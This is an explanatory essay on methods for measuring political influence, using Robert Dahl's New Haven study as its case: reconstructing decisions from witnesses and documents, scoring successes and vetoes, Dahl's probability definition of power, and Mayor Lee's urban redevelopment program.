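The list of participants should start with those who held a formal role, then add anyone who was involved in the discussions, according to a witness or document. The researcher also has to record what each person did, because knowing about a plan doesn't give someone influence over it. Most of the people Logue named had only known about the Church Street plan. But he said that William Hook, who chaired the electric company, had persuaded a reluctant businessman to go along with it, which may have affected the outcome.

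For each proposal and objection, the researcher should note the date, the person, the source and the terms then under discussion. Suppose a mayor proposes clearing six blocks in March, a bank objects in April, and the council approves four blocks in June. Without the April entry, the mayor seems to have got most of what he wanted and the bank disappears. If a witness cannot remember a date, the researcher can ask whether the event came before or after something with a known one, such as an election. (Where an AI system takes part, its logs may supply many of these dates.)

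### When accounts conflict

Accounts also differ on why the Oak Street auction took place. According to Wolfinger, Lee insisted on open bidding because he feared that voters would see a direct sale to Yale as a giveaway. Domhoff concluded from Dahl's files that Lee had been under pressure. Rival developers had complained to the New York office of the federal housing agency, which pressed the city to put the land up for bids. Lee confirmed the pressure when Domhoff interviewed him.

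Widner suggests asking whether a witness was in a position to know, whether the statement goes against the witness's interest, and whether it fits what the witness said and did elsewhere. Lee knew who had pressed him, and the admission made him look less in control, so it is more believable than a boast. But it does not rule out Wolfinger's explanation, because Lee could also have worried about voters. The reconstruction should therefore include the developers' complaint and the agency's pressure as separate steps, and treat the mayor's private motive as uncertain.

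The origin of the Redevelopment Agency, created in 1950, is harder to trace. Lee told Dahl that Henry Wells, a political scientist, had told him about the federal law, and that the two of them and an alderman had drafted the local measure in Lee's office at Yale. Domhoff found that Wells got his information from Norris Andrews, a city planner, and that the Chamber had also urged the mayor to create an agency.

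Bennett and Checkel explain several tests devised by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. An explanation must pass a "hoop test" to survive, but passing proves little. If Lee originated the proposal, he must have made it before anyone else did, so an earlier proposal from another person would rule him out. Passing a "smoking gun" test strongly supports an explanation, but failing does not refute it. A draft in Lee's handwriting, dated before any other known proposal, would be strong evidence for him, but its absence would prove little, since people lose drafts. The Chamber's letter shows that the Chamber made a proposal, but not that it was the first to do so or that it persuaded anyone. Domhoff thought it futile to look for a single initiator. Unless better-dated evidence turns up, the researcher should list several proposers and leave their order open.

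Many conflicts are easier to settle in a second interview. In *Interviews in Process Tracing evaluations*, Camacho Garland and colleagues (2025) divide the work into exploring what might have happened, testing and revising that account, and resolving remaining questions. In *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing*, Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo recommend choosing interviewees and questions to fit the explanations being tested. For the 1950 agency, it would have been useful to go back to Wells and ask who had told him about the law, and when.

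### When everyone agrees

Agreement among witnesses can mislead as well. Some of the events Dahl's informants described had taken place several years earlier. Time, Life, Harper's and the Saturday Evening Post ran admiring stories about Lee's program, and Lee had hundreds of copies of such articles mailed to potential supporters. Domhoff argues that by the time of the interviews, a shared public story may have altered people's memories, including those of witnesses with nothing to gain.

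A hypothetical calculation shows how much it matters whether witnesses are independent. Suppose a researcher initially thinks it equally likely that the mayor or the planners originated a project. If the mayor did, a witness has a 90 percent chance of crediting him. If the planners did, the witness still has a 60 percent chance of crediting the mayor because of publicity. Each independent statement crediting the mayor therefore multiplies the odds that he originated the project by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Five such statements raise the odds to 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6 to 1, which is an 88 percent chance. But if all five witnesses are repeating the same magazine story, they count as only one, and the chance is 60 percent.

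Suppose the researcher then finds a planner's memo that would be ten times as likely to exist if the planners had started the project than if they had not. Combined with the testimony of the five dependent witnesses, the memo puts the odds at nearly 7 to 1 in favor of the planners. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a principle that Bennett and Checkel draw from Bayesian reasoning, the practice of revising the probability of an explanation as evidence arrives. Once testimony becomes so repetitive that the researcher expects it, more of the same no longer helps to choose between explanations.

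The researcher should ask witnesses how they learned what they are reporting and look for documents that predate the publicity. Widner points out that someone who joined late may know less about a decision but be less prone to groupthink. People who left the city before the program became famous would have been worth finding for a similar reason.

### What survives for others to check

Yale University Library holds Dahl's research papers. SNAC's *Robert Alan Dahl papers 1910-1959 1957-1959*, an entry in an online directory of archives, lists three boxes of interview notes, transcripts, survey responses and background material. A research archive makes the data from the 1959 voter survey available to its member institutions. Lee's and Logue's papers became available at Yale in the 1990s.

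Dahl also gave Domhoff access to the interview transcripts, which Domhoff used to argue against Dahl's conclusions. Domhoff chose the published excerpts as a critic, so anyone weighing his argument should read them alongside the rest of the interviews. For unrecorded conversations, later researchers can use the notes to check Dahl's conclusions, but they have no recording to verify the notes.

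## Scoring initiations, vetoes and defeats

Once Dahl's team had reconstructed a decision, it had to say who had won. *Who Governs?* offers what Dahl called a rough test of influence. The researcher counts how often a person does any of the following:

- gets an important policy adopted although others oppose it;
- vetoes a policy that someone else has put forward;
- puts forward a policy that nobody opposes.

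The last item is surprising because Dahl's 1958 critique had ruled out agreed decisions as evidence that a particular group rules. Bachrach and Baratz made a similar point in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963). They thought it was a mistake to measure people's power by how many of their desires they achieve, because a person can have power only in relation to someone else.

But Dahl also wanted the count to show who led in each issue-area, and a mayor who thinks of a park and gets it built has led, even if no one opposed him. A reader could still misread the mayor's total as proof that he was stronger than the city's bankers, when some of his successes may have met no resistance. Listing opposed and unopposed successes separately would prevent this misreading.

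### The steps in Appendix B

Appendix B of the book turns the test into a procedure. In paraphrase:

1. Compare only people who take a direct part in decisions within a single issue-area.
2. Use decisions in which the number of direct participants stays more or less the same over the period.
3. Assume that three results are of roughly equal strength: the adoption of a participant's proposal against opposition, the adoption of one without opposition, and the rejection of one.
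4. Count each participant's successful initiations and vetoes, and each participant's failures.
5. Consider one participant more influential than another if he has a larger share of all the successes, or if he succeeds in a larger proportion of his attempts.

The limit on the number of participants matters because the ranking uses each person's share of the successes. If twice as many people took part in later decisions, these shares would tend to fall, even if nobody had become less effective.

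Assuming equal strength lets the researcher add the results together. Dahl stated this assumption without trying to show that it was true. Under it, winning approval for a bitterly contested highway counts as much as winning approval for an uncontested one or defeating a minor proposal.

The last step allows two rankings, one by share of successes and one by success rate. Dahl joined them with an "or" and gave no rule for cases where they differ. They can easily differ, because the most active people usually have more defeats as well as more successes.

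### The redevelopment count

Dahl counted 57 successes in redevelopment from 1954 to 1958. Lee and Logue, the Development Administrator, had half of them, and another 23 people or agencies shared the rest. Lee and Logue also had the most defeats, and Lee alone had seven.

Half of 57 is about 28. Even if Lee had been responsible for all 28 successes, his seven defeats would give him a success rate of 28 in 35, or 80 percent. Anyone whose only proposal was adopted has a rate of 100 percent, so a ranking by rate would put that person above the mayor who ran the program. Dahl's finding that Lee and Logue led redevelopment depends on their share of the successes.

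Lee's defeats are still useful because they show that other people could stop some of what he tried, which a list of his successes would not show. They also make it less likely that his score was high because he proposed only what everyone already wanted.

The other participants' scores are much less reliable. If 23 people or agencies shared about 28 successes, most must have had exactly one. Changing a single doubtful judgment about who proposed something would double such a score or remove the participant from the list. The count supports the claim that two people stood far above the rest, but not a ranking of the others. In addition, some entries were agencies, whose many members shared one score, while Lee and Logue were scored separately even though they worked closely together.

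Readers could also disagree about what the concentration meant. *A Critique of the Pluralist Model* (1969) rates Dahl's methods far above Hunter's but finds some of Dahl's results not very different from those of the elitists. It attributes much of the contrast between the two men to how they interpreted and appraised their data. Two people had half the successes in redevelopment in a city of more than 150,000, which is a high concentration of direct influence. Dahl thought it mattered that one of the two had to win elections, that the other worked for him, and that mostly different people led in the other issue-areas. The count of successes does not show which of these facts deserves more emphasis.

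### Power as a difference between two probabilities

Dahl had a theory of what such a count should measure before he had any New Haven results. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), he imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do so, but he has no power over them, since they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends traffic left or right at a junction where most cars normally go straight does have power over the drivers, because they do something they would not otherwise have done.

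The formula expresses this as a difference between two probabilities:

M = p1 − p2

Here p1 is the probability that B does x if A takes a certain action, and p2 is the probability that B does x if A does not. M stands for *Macht*, the German word for power. Suppose the chance that the Senate votes to raise taxes is 0.4 if the president appeals for the increase on national television and 0.1 if he does not. The president's power over the Senate, by this means and on this matter, is then 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

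In another of Dahl's examples, a student, Jones, has a one in a hundred chance of reading a book over the holidays. Asking him politely leaves that chance unchanged, so M is zero. Threatening to fail him raises it to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. M reaches its maximum of 1 when B always does x if A acts and never does x otherwise. M can also be negative. If a father's request that his son stay home and mow the lawn always sends the boy swimming, when he would otherwise have stayed home, M is −1.

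Dahl adds two conditions: A must have some connection to B, and A must act before B responds. In his example, a company's top officials comply whenever the president announces a new policy, but the head of the sales department had proposed every one of those policies to the president first. A researcher who starts with the announcement would wrongly credit the president. Similarly, if Logue devised a project and Lee announced it, or if Lee wanted it and Logue drew it up, the dates of their private conversations would matter more than the date of the public proposal.

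The formula also shows why Appendix B keeps to one issue-area at a time. Dahl could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought it impossible to say which of them had more power without first deciding that the two sets of people and actions were comparable, and no general theory can settle whether they are. The comparison is easy when the people and actions being influenced are the same. Suppose the chance that two-thirds of the Democratic senators support a school-aid bill is 0.6 whatever a professor does, but 0.8 when the majority leader works for it. The leader then has more power over them on that bill.

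### What the count leaves out of the formula

The New Haven count records what happened when people acted, so a person's success rate estimates p1. The number of successes is that rate multiplied by the number of attempts. Neither figure accounts for p2, the chance that the same thing would have happened anyway.

In a hypothetical example, a mayor makes 20 proposals and the city adopts 16. A tenants' lawyer makes five, and the city adopts three. The mayor has more successes and a higher success rate, 80 percent to the lawyer's 60. But suppose 14 of the mayor's proposals would have gone through without him, because federal officials or the council already wanted them, and none of the lawyer's would have. The mayor's M is then 0.8 − 0.7, or 0.1, because he changed two outcomes with 20 proposals. The lawyer's M is 0.6, because the lawyer changed three outcomes with five.

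This is the problem of luck, in which some people get what they want because events were already going their way, like the man on the corner who tells drivers to keep to the right when they already do. An auditor may be able to rerun a case with and without an AI system's advice, but nobody can rerun New Haven's history without Lee to find the true p2. Wolfinger's comparison with other cities does give a rough idea. Most cities of New Haven's size had some redevelopment, so New Haven would quite likely have had some under another mayor, but a program as large as Lee's was much less likely. If Lee made a difference, it was probably more to the program's size than to its existence, and a tally that counts each adopted proposal as one success cannot show this.

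### The Senate ranking and its two traps

Dahl had already tried to measure influence with real votes. With his colleagues March and Nasatir, he ranked the 34 US senators who held office continuously from early 1946 to late 1954. He used this study to show how a sound definition changes when a researcher has to work with the available data.

Ideally, one would compare the probability that the Senate passed a bill when a senator worked for it (p1), when he worked against it (p2) and when he did nothing (p3). The senator's power when he supports a bill is p1 − p3, and his power when he opposes one is p3 − p2. Adding the two gives p1 − p2, because p3 cancels out. This helps because a senator's recorded vote is nearly always for or against, and the record does not show on which bills he did nothing.

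The three researchers used a related method that compared senators in pairs. They usually ranked one senator above another if the Senate was more likely to pass a measure that the first favored and the second opposed than one that the second favored and the first opposed. Of the 561 possible pairs, they tabulated 158 for foreign policy and 206 for tax and economic policy.

The rankings differed greatly between the two fields. Warren Magnuson of Washington tied for first on foreign policy but was in the bottom group on taxes. Harry Byrd of Virginia was in the top group on taxes and the bottom group on foreign policy. Only three senators, Walter George, Clyde Hoey and Burnet Maybank, were in the top group for both. Dahl accused Hunter of missing this sort of difference by asking informants to name leaders for projects in general.

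The researchers had to infer what each senator had done before a vote from how he voted. Dahl saw that this would produce false leaders, and named two kinds. A "chameleon" takes no position beforehand, guesses which side will win and votes with it. If he always guesses correctly, every bill he votes for passes and every bill he votes against fails. His p1 is 1, his p2 is 0 and his score is the highest possible, although the Senate has influenced him and he has influenced nobody. A "satellite" follows another member. If Hoey had always voted as George did, he would have ranked as high as George without affecting any votes. Dahl had no evidence that Hoey did this, but the voting record could not rule it out.

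The remedy is to find out what each senator did before the vote and to ignore the cases in which he merely went along. Dahl doubted that anyone could get such evidence for large numbers of past votes, and asked where it would exist if it did not exist for the Senate. The New Haven interviews and Wolfinger's year in City Hall provided some evidence of this kind, though for far fewer decisions. The scoring rule also helped because it credited only those who initiated or blocked a proposal, so an alderman who joined the winning side at the last minute got no credit.

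Both traps remain in a different form. An official can act as a chameleon by finding out what a majority already wants and proposing it first, or as a satellite by putting his name to someone else's proposal. Either way, he appears in the count as a successful initiator.

Dahl ended the article with an imaginary conversation. One speaker suggests giving up the general concept of power because researchers in practice measure many different things, which could be labeled Power 1, Power 2 and so on. The other replies that the concept is still worth having because it shows how each practical measure falls short. The New Haven score falls short mainly because it lacks p2, but some of its faults arise earlier, when a researcher decides what happened and who gets the credit.

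### Proposals that people never make

Suppose a mayor has ten projects in mind, and a bank whose loans the city needs would block four of them. If he proposes all ten, he scores six successes and four defeats, and the bank scores four vetoes. If he knows what the bank will accept and proposes only those six, he scores six successes and no defeats, and the bank scores nothing. The city gets the same six projects either way, and the bank has the same effect on which projects go ahead.

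The political scientist Carl Friedrich drew attention to such anticipated reactions in 1937. They distort the success rate even more than the count. In the example, the mayor's success rate rises from 60 to 100 percent because he has learned to give way in advance, so a perfect record may be a sign of caution.

Grabisch and Rusinowska, who build mathematical models of influence, separate a person's original inclination from the final decision and measure influence by the gap between them. Applying this distinction to the mayor would require evidence of what he wanted before he considered the bank. That evidence might come from early drafts, notes of private meetings, or an aide who remembers a project the mayor dropped. If the researcher finds that the mayor dropped four projects because of the bank, those cases belong in the record beside the vetoes. Without such evidence, the researcher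 cannot tell whether the bank shapes the mayor's program or has no interest in it.

### What counts as a veto

In *Power in New Haven*, Morriss complains that Dahl never explains what he means by a veto. Appendix B lists the rejection of a proposal as a result to count, but somebody still has to decide who caused the rejection. Morriss takes a veto to mean that one person, or at least a minority, prevents a measure from passing. Such a person is certainly powerful, but Morriss thinks the proper counterpart of successfully initiating a policy is successfully initiating opposition to it.

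The two definitions can give different scores for the same event. Suppose an alderman starts a campaign against a parking garage, ten neighborhood groups join, and the council rejects the garage by 25 votes to 8. If a veto requires one person or a minority to block a measure, there was no veto, because a majority rejected the garage. If leading the opposition counts, the alderman has one success. If everyone who opposed the garage gets credit, the alderman and the ten groups have 11 successes, and the 25 council members who voted against it may have 25 more. The choice of rule could move a participant with few proposals of his own a long way up or down the ranking.

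Morriss's suggestion is the most consistent with the rest of the count, since in both cases it gives credit for starting something that succeeds. It would miss a person who says nothing in public but whose refusal alone can defeat a proposal, such as a federal official who declines to release a grant. A researcher could record leading the opposition and making the decisive refusal as separate kinds of success.

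### Partners and backers

Joint proposals raise a similar problem. Suppose a project can go ahead only if the mayor and at least one of two banks support it, and all three do. One researcher might give each of them a full success, so that one project counts as three successes. Another might give each a third of a success. Both methods give the mayor and each bank equal credit, even though the project needed the mayor but only one of the banks.

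Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised a measure in 1954 that does account for it. As William Riker explains in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964), one lists every order in which the members of a group could join a coalition and notes who is pivotal in each, meaning whose arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each member's power is the share of orders in which he is pivotal. With three members, there are six orders. The mayor is pivotal in the four orders in which he comes second or third. When he comes first, the next bank to join is pivotal. The mayor therefore gets four-sixths of the credit and each bank gets one-sixth.

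This divides credit better when the researcher knows whose consent was necessary. However, it describes positions under a set of rules, so a bank that had to be persuaded to support the project gets the same sixth as a bank that organized it. The researcher would still need to reconstruct who did what.

Some proposers depend on a backer who is not formally a partner. Morriss's example is Sidney Silverman, a British member of Parliament whose bill to abolish hanging was heading for failure until the government rearranged parliamentary business to make sure it passed. By Dahl's test, Silverman successfully initiated an important policy over opposition. Morriss accepts that Silverman was energetic but denies that he had the power to pass the bill on his own.

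To apply the formula to this case, suppose for illustration that the bill had a 10 percent chance with Silverman alone and a 90 percent chance with the government's help. The government's help then added 0.8 to the bill's chances. If another member would probably have introduced a similar bill, and the government's help would have given that one a 70 percent chance, Silverman's contribution was only 0.2. If nobody else would have introduced one, his contribution was 0.9. In that case he and the government were both nearly indispensable, and it would be a mistake to give the government all the credit.

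New Haven had a comparable case a few years after Dahl's research. Morriss cites an account by William Lee Miller in which the rebuilding of the city center seemed likely to fail in the mid-1960s until Mayor Lee persuaded Macy's to open a store there. One of Lee's administrators admitted that it would have been awful if Macy's had refused. A count of proposals would credit Lee with a success and omit Macy's. Yet the company could have withheld something the project badly needed, which suggests that it had considerable influence, though Lee also exercised influence by persuading it. A full record would list the company's decision as a separate step and note what Lee offered in return.

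### Equal weights and a ranking that reverses

Adding up successes also requires deciding how much each one is worth. In the following invented data, a department head makes many routine proposals, a tenants' group takes up a few substantial matters, and a bank concentrates on major decisions. A routine success is worth 1 point, a substantial one 4 and a major one 10.

| Participant | Successes | Defeats | Success rate | Routine, substantial and major successes | Weighted total |
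|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department head | 10 | 10 | 50% | 10, 0, 0 | 10 |
| Tenants' group | 4 | 1 | 80% | 1, 3, 0 | 13 |
| Bank | 3 | 2 | 60% | 0, 1, 2 | 24 |

The department head has the most successes, followed by the tenants' group and then the bank. Weighting successes by importance reverses that order. The tenants' group has the highest success rate, followed by the bank and then the department head. Each participant is therefore the most influential by one of the three methods, although nobody disputes who won what.

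The weighted ranking is no more definitive than the others, because somebody has to choose the weights. If a substantial success were worth 2 points and a major one 3, the department head would lead again, still with 10 points, followed by the bank with 8 and the tenants' group with 7. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, the department head and the bank would tie at 10. A researcher who uses weights should fix them before counting and report how much they would have to change to alter the ranking.

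The redevelopment count allows a rough check of this kind. If Lee and Logue split their successes about equally, each had around 14. Someone with one success would overtake either man only if that success was worth more than 14 times Lee's or Logue's average success. Few of the successes on Dahl's list could plausibly be worth that much more, since Lee and Logue were involved in the largest projects as well as the small ones. Changing the weights would therefore probably leave them at the top, as long as the list contains the right events.

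Petras denied that it did, because it left out corporate decisions. He also thought a study of redevelopment should establish who profited, who lost their homes, and whether people paid in proportion to what they received. A researcher could use this information to set the weights. A corporation's decision to close a plant with several thousand workers might well deserve more than 14 times the weight of an average redevelopment proposal, but weighting can't account for a decision that the researcher never listed.

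## Schools, party nominations and the city charter

Dahl's team also studied the schools and the choice of candidates for mayor, to check whether Lee and Logue led there as they did in redevelopment. Lee had a large part in both, but the people around him were different in each. In 1958 he also lost a fight over the city charter, which was outside the three issue-areas.

### Who chose the candidates for mayor

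Formally, each party's members controlled its nominations. Voters enrolled as Democrats or Republicans chose the committee members and delegates who picked their party's candidates. From 1955, Connecticut also let a challenger with enough support force a primary, in which enrolled members voted directly on the candidates.

In the contests Dahl reconstructed, no more than about half a dozen leaders chose each mayoral candidate, and the delegates then approved their choice. These leaders were party politicians, and neither the Social nor the Economic Notables helped them choose.

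Lee's 1953 nomination shows why a researcher has to look beyond public events. Lee had already lost twice, and early that year he said he was unsure about running again. He then announced that he would run because political friends had brought him a petition with many hundreds of signatures. According to Domhoff, Dahl's files record that Lee organized the petition drive himself. A researcher who relied on the newspapers would have credited the petitioners with drafting a reluctant candidate.

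Lee's friends at Yale then formed a committee called Independents for Lee, and three of its members helped write his platform. Because the committee formed after he had announced, it is better evidence of who helped him win the election than of who got him the nomination.

Lee lost by 4,100 votes in the mostly Italian precincts that usually voted Republican and won by 3,200 in the mostly Irish, Democratic ones. He won the election because he carried the rest of the city by almost 4,500. A Democrat who appealed only to the party's usual precincts would have lost, so the party's leaders could not nominate just anyone. Dahl attributed this indirect influence to ordinary voters, and a tally of who proposed each candidate would not record it.

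DiCenzo and William Celentano, two politicians from the city's large Italian community, rose to the top of the Republican Party. Celentano became mayor after the 1945 election and held the office until Lee beat him in 1953. Dahl thought newcomers could fairly easily join the small set of people who were highly active in politics. These two careers support his view, at least for a group with many votes and politicians ready to organize them, but they are weaker evidence about other groups. *Power in New Haven* quotes a critic, C. T. Burtenshaw, who found no sign that any decision-maker between 1950 and 1957 was Black.

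In the 1959 Democratic primary, two years after the last election on Dahl's list, party members had a chance to overrule their leaders. The challenger, Damiani, lost by more than four to one. The party organization may have brought its own supporters to the polls while other members stayed at home, or most enrolled Democrats may have been satisfied with Lee, who had won re-election in 1955 by 20,000 votes. Turnout figures for each ward would help distinguish these explanations. If the organization made the difference, the margin should have been widest where its workers were most active.

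Whichever explanation is right, the primary could still matter despite the lopsided result. Leaders who know that members can reject their candidate have a reason to avoid an unpopular one, and if they always do, no challenger will come close.

Treating nominations as a single issue-area also creates a difficulty, because neither party's leaders had a say in the other's nomination. If the researcher puts both groups on one list, a dozen people appear to share influence over nominations, although each candidate depended on only half of them. Separate lists describe the facts better and make influence within each party look more concentrated.

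### Who decided school matters

Three of the eight school decisions concerned staff, two concerned money and two concerned services for pupils, while the sale of the old high schools was a property deal. (The "ratio plan", one of the staff proposals, was of a type that usually sets the pay for each post as a fixed multiple of a basic teacher's salary.)

In all but a few instances, the people who successfully proposed or vetoed something held an official position in the school system. Dahl credited more than half of the successes to Lee and his appointees to the Board of Education, and most of the others to school officials such as the superintendent. No Economic Notable played a role in these decisions, and only a handful of Social Notables did.

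The share for Lee and his appointees counts them together. If Lee told the board members what to propose, their successes were really his. But they may have acted on their own ideas, in which case his influence lay in choosing them, and he may have had no view on the rules for promoting teachers. A researcher could look for occasions when the board members and the mayor disagreed, and see who gave way. Without such cases, the safest conclusion is that people the mayor had chosen exercised official leadership of the schools.

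This pattern still differs from redevelopment, where Lee shared the lead with one appointee, Logue. School administrators had their own area of influence, and the bankers and developers who appear throughout the redevelopment story are missing here. Dahl could therefore argue that leadership was specialized and that the mayor was the main link between fields.

### The Board of Finance

Domhoff thinks Dahl looked for influence over the schools in the wrong place. He writes that New Haven, unlike most American cities, put school finances under a Board of Finance. The mayor appointed its members, most of whom were business people. The Board recommended a tax rate, which the elected Board of Aldermen could raise but not lower. It also drew up a budget estimate for each department, which the aldermen could cut but not increase.

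The second rule mattered most for the schools. Suppose school officials asked for $9 million and the Board of Finance set its estimate at $8 million. The aldermen could approve $8 million or less, but they could not restore the missing million, even if all 33 of them wanted to. The rule on taxes gave business much less protection, because the aldermen could set a higher rate than the Board recommended. But a higher rate would not have let them give the schools more than the Board's estimate.

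Domhoff concludes that business had a "hammerlock" on the schools and that Lee could do nothing for them without business approval. If he is right, the absence of Economic Notables from the school decisions is little evidence that they lacked power over the schools. They had no need to argue about eye tests or promotions if people like themselves had already set the total that the schools could spend.

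Dahl himself wrote that business people predominated on the Board of Finance, and he recognized that business leaders' main concern with the schools was their cost. But he also stressed how much influence a mayor could gain through appointments, and the mayor appointed the Board's members. A mayor who wanted to spend more on schools could look for business people who agreed with him, and a banker who owed his seat to Lee might hesitate to refuse him.

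Dahl and Domhoff disagree partly about how to classify appointees. Dahl grouped the Board of Education with the mayor because the mayor had appointed its members. By that rule, the Board of Finance also belongs with the mayor, but Domhoff assigns it to business because of its members' occupations. If occupation is the rule, the Board of Education should be divided the same way, and some of the successes credited to the mayor's side would go to the groups its members came from. Either rule is defensible, but if a researcher uses one for education and the other for finance, the choice of rules will determine which side is credited with more successes.

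The Board members' actions would be better evidence than who appointed them or where they worked. For each year, the researcher could compare the amounts that school officials requested, Lee supported, the Board estimated and the aldermen finally voted. If the Board repeatedly cut requests that Lee had backed, Domhoff would have a strong case. If it usually accepted Lee's figure, its business members probably served more to make his budget look respectable than to control it. Domhoff supports his claim with the Board's powers and membership, but cites no occasion when it refused Lee money for the schools. His evidence shows that the Board could have controlled school spending but not whether it did, the same complaint Dahl made about Mills.

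Dahl's count also has a gap here. School budgets were one of his eight decisions, so the Board of Finance was directly involved in at least one, yet he found no Economic Notables with any role. Perhaps the business people on the Board owned too little to qualify for his list of notables. They may also have approved budgets without formally proposing or vetoing anything, which the scoring rule would not have credited. Or school officials may have trimmed their requests to what they expected the Board to accept. The first explanation would leave Dahl's finding about the Economic Notables intact but would show that smaller business people had a say in school spending. The others would mean the count understated the Board's influence.

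The simplest fix is to define an issue-area by a result, such as how much the city spends on each pupil, and to include every body that helped decide it. A researcher studying "schools" naturally starts with the Board of Education, but the Board of Finance would have been one of the first places to look if the issue had been "school spending".

### One sale on two possible lists

The sale of the old high schools to Yale raises a similar problem. Dahl put it under education, but Domhoff counts it as part of Yale's backing for redevelopment.

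An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that, before counting the sale, Lee has 13 successes in redevelopment and six in the schools, while Yale has two in redevelopment and none in the schools. The researcher then credits each with one success for the sale.

| Where the sale is listed | Lee: redevelopment | Lee: schools | Yale: redevelopment | Yale: schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools only | 13 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
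| Redevelopment only | 14 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 14 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Classifying the sale differently hardly changes Lee's position. It changes Yale's a good deal, because Yale has few successes and each one makes a larger difference. If the sale is counted under redevelopment, Yale has 50 percent more successes in that field and no part in the schools. If it is counted under schools, Yale looks weaker in redevelopment but becomes one of the few participants with influence in two fields.

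Dahl's choice therefore only partly favored his conclusions. It made Yale seem less important in redevelopment, which suited his view that the university was politically weak. But it also gave Yale a place in a second issue-area, and he would have expected such overlap if a single elite had governed the city.

Listing the sale twice would make the overlap between leaders in the two areas look larger than it was, because everyone who took part in this single event would appear in both. The researcher could instead divide the sale into parts. The decision to replace the old schools and the choice of new sites would go under education, and the terms on which Yale got the land would go under redevelopment. The parts could together count as one decision, so that dividing the sale doesn't create extra successes. The list would then show who wanted new schools and who wanted the land, and these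 may not have been the same people.

### The charter defeat of 1958

In 1958 Lee and the business members of a commission he had appointed supported a new city charter that would have given the mayor's office more formal authority. John Golden, the leader of Lee's own party, secretly worked against the proposal, and it failed.

Newspaper files would have shown little sign of this. Golden was the state's Democratic national committeeman, and the year before, TIME's *Forward Look in Connecticut* had quoted him as saying, "I'm for Dick Lee for anything." Many Democrats then hoped Lee would run for governor or the US Senate. A researcher who relied on public statements would have counted Golden among the mayor's firmest allies and looked elsewhere for the charter's opponents.

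The two positions were less contradictory than they seem. Golden had praised Lee as a candidate for other offices, and the charter concerned the powers of the mayor. If Lee left for another office, a stronger mayor's office would pass to someone Golden might not be able to influence. Even if Lee stayed, a mayor with more authority would have needed the party organization less. These motives are plausible, but they are inferred from Golden's interests, and such an inference is weaker evidence than a letter or a witness to a private conversation.

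Golden's opposition also does not prove that he caused the defeat. Voters might have rejected the charter anyway, because they distrusted a powerful mayor or saw no reason for a change. Ward results would help test this, as with the Damiani primary. If Golden's opposition was decisive, the charter should have done unusually badly in the wards where Democratic workers were strongest and Lee normally did well. Evidence from the mayor's staff also needs some caution, since people who have lost a vote may blame a disloyal ally rather than their own campaign.

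Still, the defeat is hard to reconcile with the view that Lee was a boss who controlled the city. He could lead redevelopment and choose school board members, but he could not make Golden, his own party's leader, support a change that threatened the party organization. Lee's coalition worked when each member gained something, and Golden apparently expected the charter change to leave him worse off.

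The case is also some evidence against the view that business ruled through the mayor, because Lee and prominent business people were on the same side and lost. By Dahl's 1958 test, this makes it more useful than a decision on which everyone agreed. But its value depends on how much the business members cared. Backing a charter as a member of the mayor's commission took little effort, and they lost neither land nor money when it failed, so the defeat is weaker evidence about their power than a defeat over taxes or a downtown site would have been.

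The tallies for redevelopment, education and nominations did not cover the charter, so they did not count it as a defeat for Lee or a veto by Golden. Golden appears in them mainly as someone who helped choose candidates. Lee's seven defeats in redevelopment also do not include the charter, which concerned his own powers as mayor. A researcher who wants to know how far a leader's influence extends should therefore trace at least a few major proposals that the leader is known to have lost, in any field, and report them separately from the scores.

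## Urban redevelopment under Mayor Lee

Lee failed to get the mayor's office strengthened in 1958, but he was already running one of the most expensive rebuilding programs in the country for a city of New Haven's size. By 1972, according to Domhoff, New Haven had received $1,018 in federal renewal grants per resident, while the next-highest cities, Newark and Boston, had received $453 and $409. Dahl and Wolfinger gave most of the credit for the program to the mayor and a few people he hired. Dahl also thought it could not have gone ahead without business support.

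### How a city could afford it

A slum block usually costs more to buy and clear than anyone will pay for the empty land, so private developers tend to leave it alone. Under the Housing Act of 1949, a local agency could buy the properties, forcing a sale if an owner refused, then move the occupants out, demolish the buildings and sell the land to someone who agreed to build what the city wanted there. The federal government paid up to two-thirds of the difference between what the agency spent and what it got for the land, and the city had to pay the rest.

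The city's third did not have to be in cash. If the city built a school, street or parking garage that served the project area, it could add the expense to the project's cost and count it toward its own share. Suppose a city spends $9 million on buying and clearing land and sells it for $3 million. The net cost is $6 million, of which the federal government pays $4 million and the city $2 million. If the city also builds a $1.5 million school in the area, which it needed anyway, the net cost rises to $7.5 million, the federal share to $5 million and the city's share to $2.5 million. The school covers $1.5 million of the city's share, so the city owes only $1 million in cash. With a $3 million school, it would owe no cash.

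New Haven kept its cash share down by using public works in this way. In 1957, TIME reported that the federal government had earmarked $39 million for land purchases and clearance around Church Street, while the city would spend $7 million on parking for 3,200 cars. If the $39 million had all been a grant, the city's one-third share would have been $19.5 million, and the parking could have covered more than a third of that. The actual split is uncertain because such federal figures often included loans. For Oak Street, TIME reported $6.6 million in federal grants and loans and $1.7 million in cash from the city. The state paid for the highway through the area, which also gave New Haven a new road into downtown.

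These rules made large projects politically attractive. A mayor could announce a plan worth tens of millions of dollars, most of it federal or private money, and ask local taxpayers for comparatively little. But the rules were the same for every city, so they cannot explain why New Haven redeveloped so much more than other cities did.

### From stalled plans to demolition

Most of the plans from the 1940s were not carried out, and the Redevelopment Agency, created in 1950, had cleared no land by the time Celentano left office.

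Celentano had beaten Lee by 712 votes in 1949 and by two in 1951. Lee came from a working-class Catholic family and went from high school to a reporting job at the Journal-Courier. According to *Richard Lee's Urban Renewal in New Haven*, he became an alderman at 23 and helped draft the planning commission's first budget. He later ran Yale's public relations. So by the time he became mayor, he knew the newspapers, the Democratic organization, the planners and the university, all of which he would need for redevelopment.

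Lee told Dahl that he became interested in the program during the 1951 campaign, when he visited tenements on Oak Street that had no gas or electricity and came out feeling sick. He said he then began to think of the planners' ideas as a way to help the people living there. His account may be true, but he gave it after the program had made him famous, and redevelopment was not a prominent theme of his next campaign.

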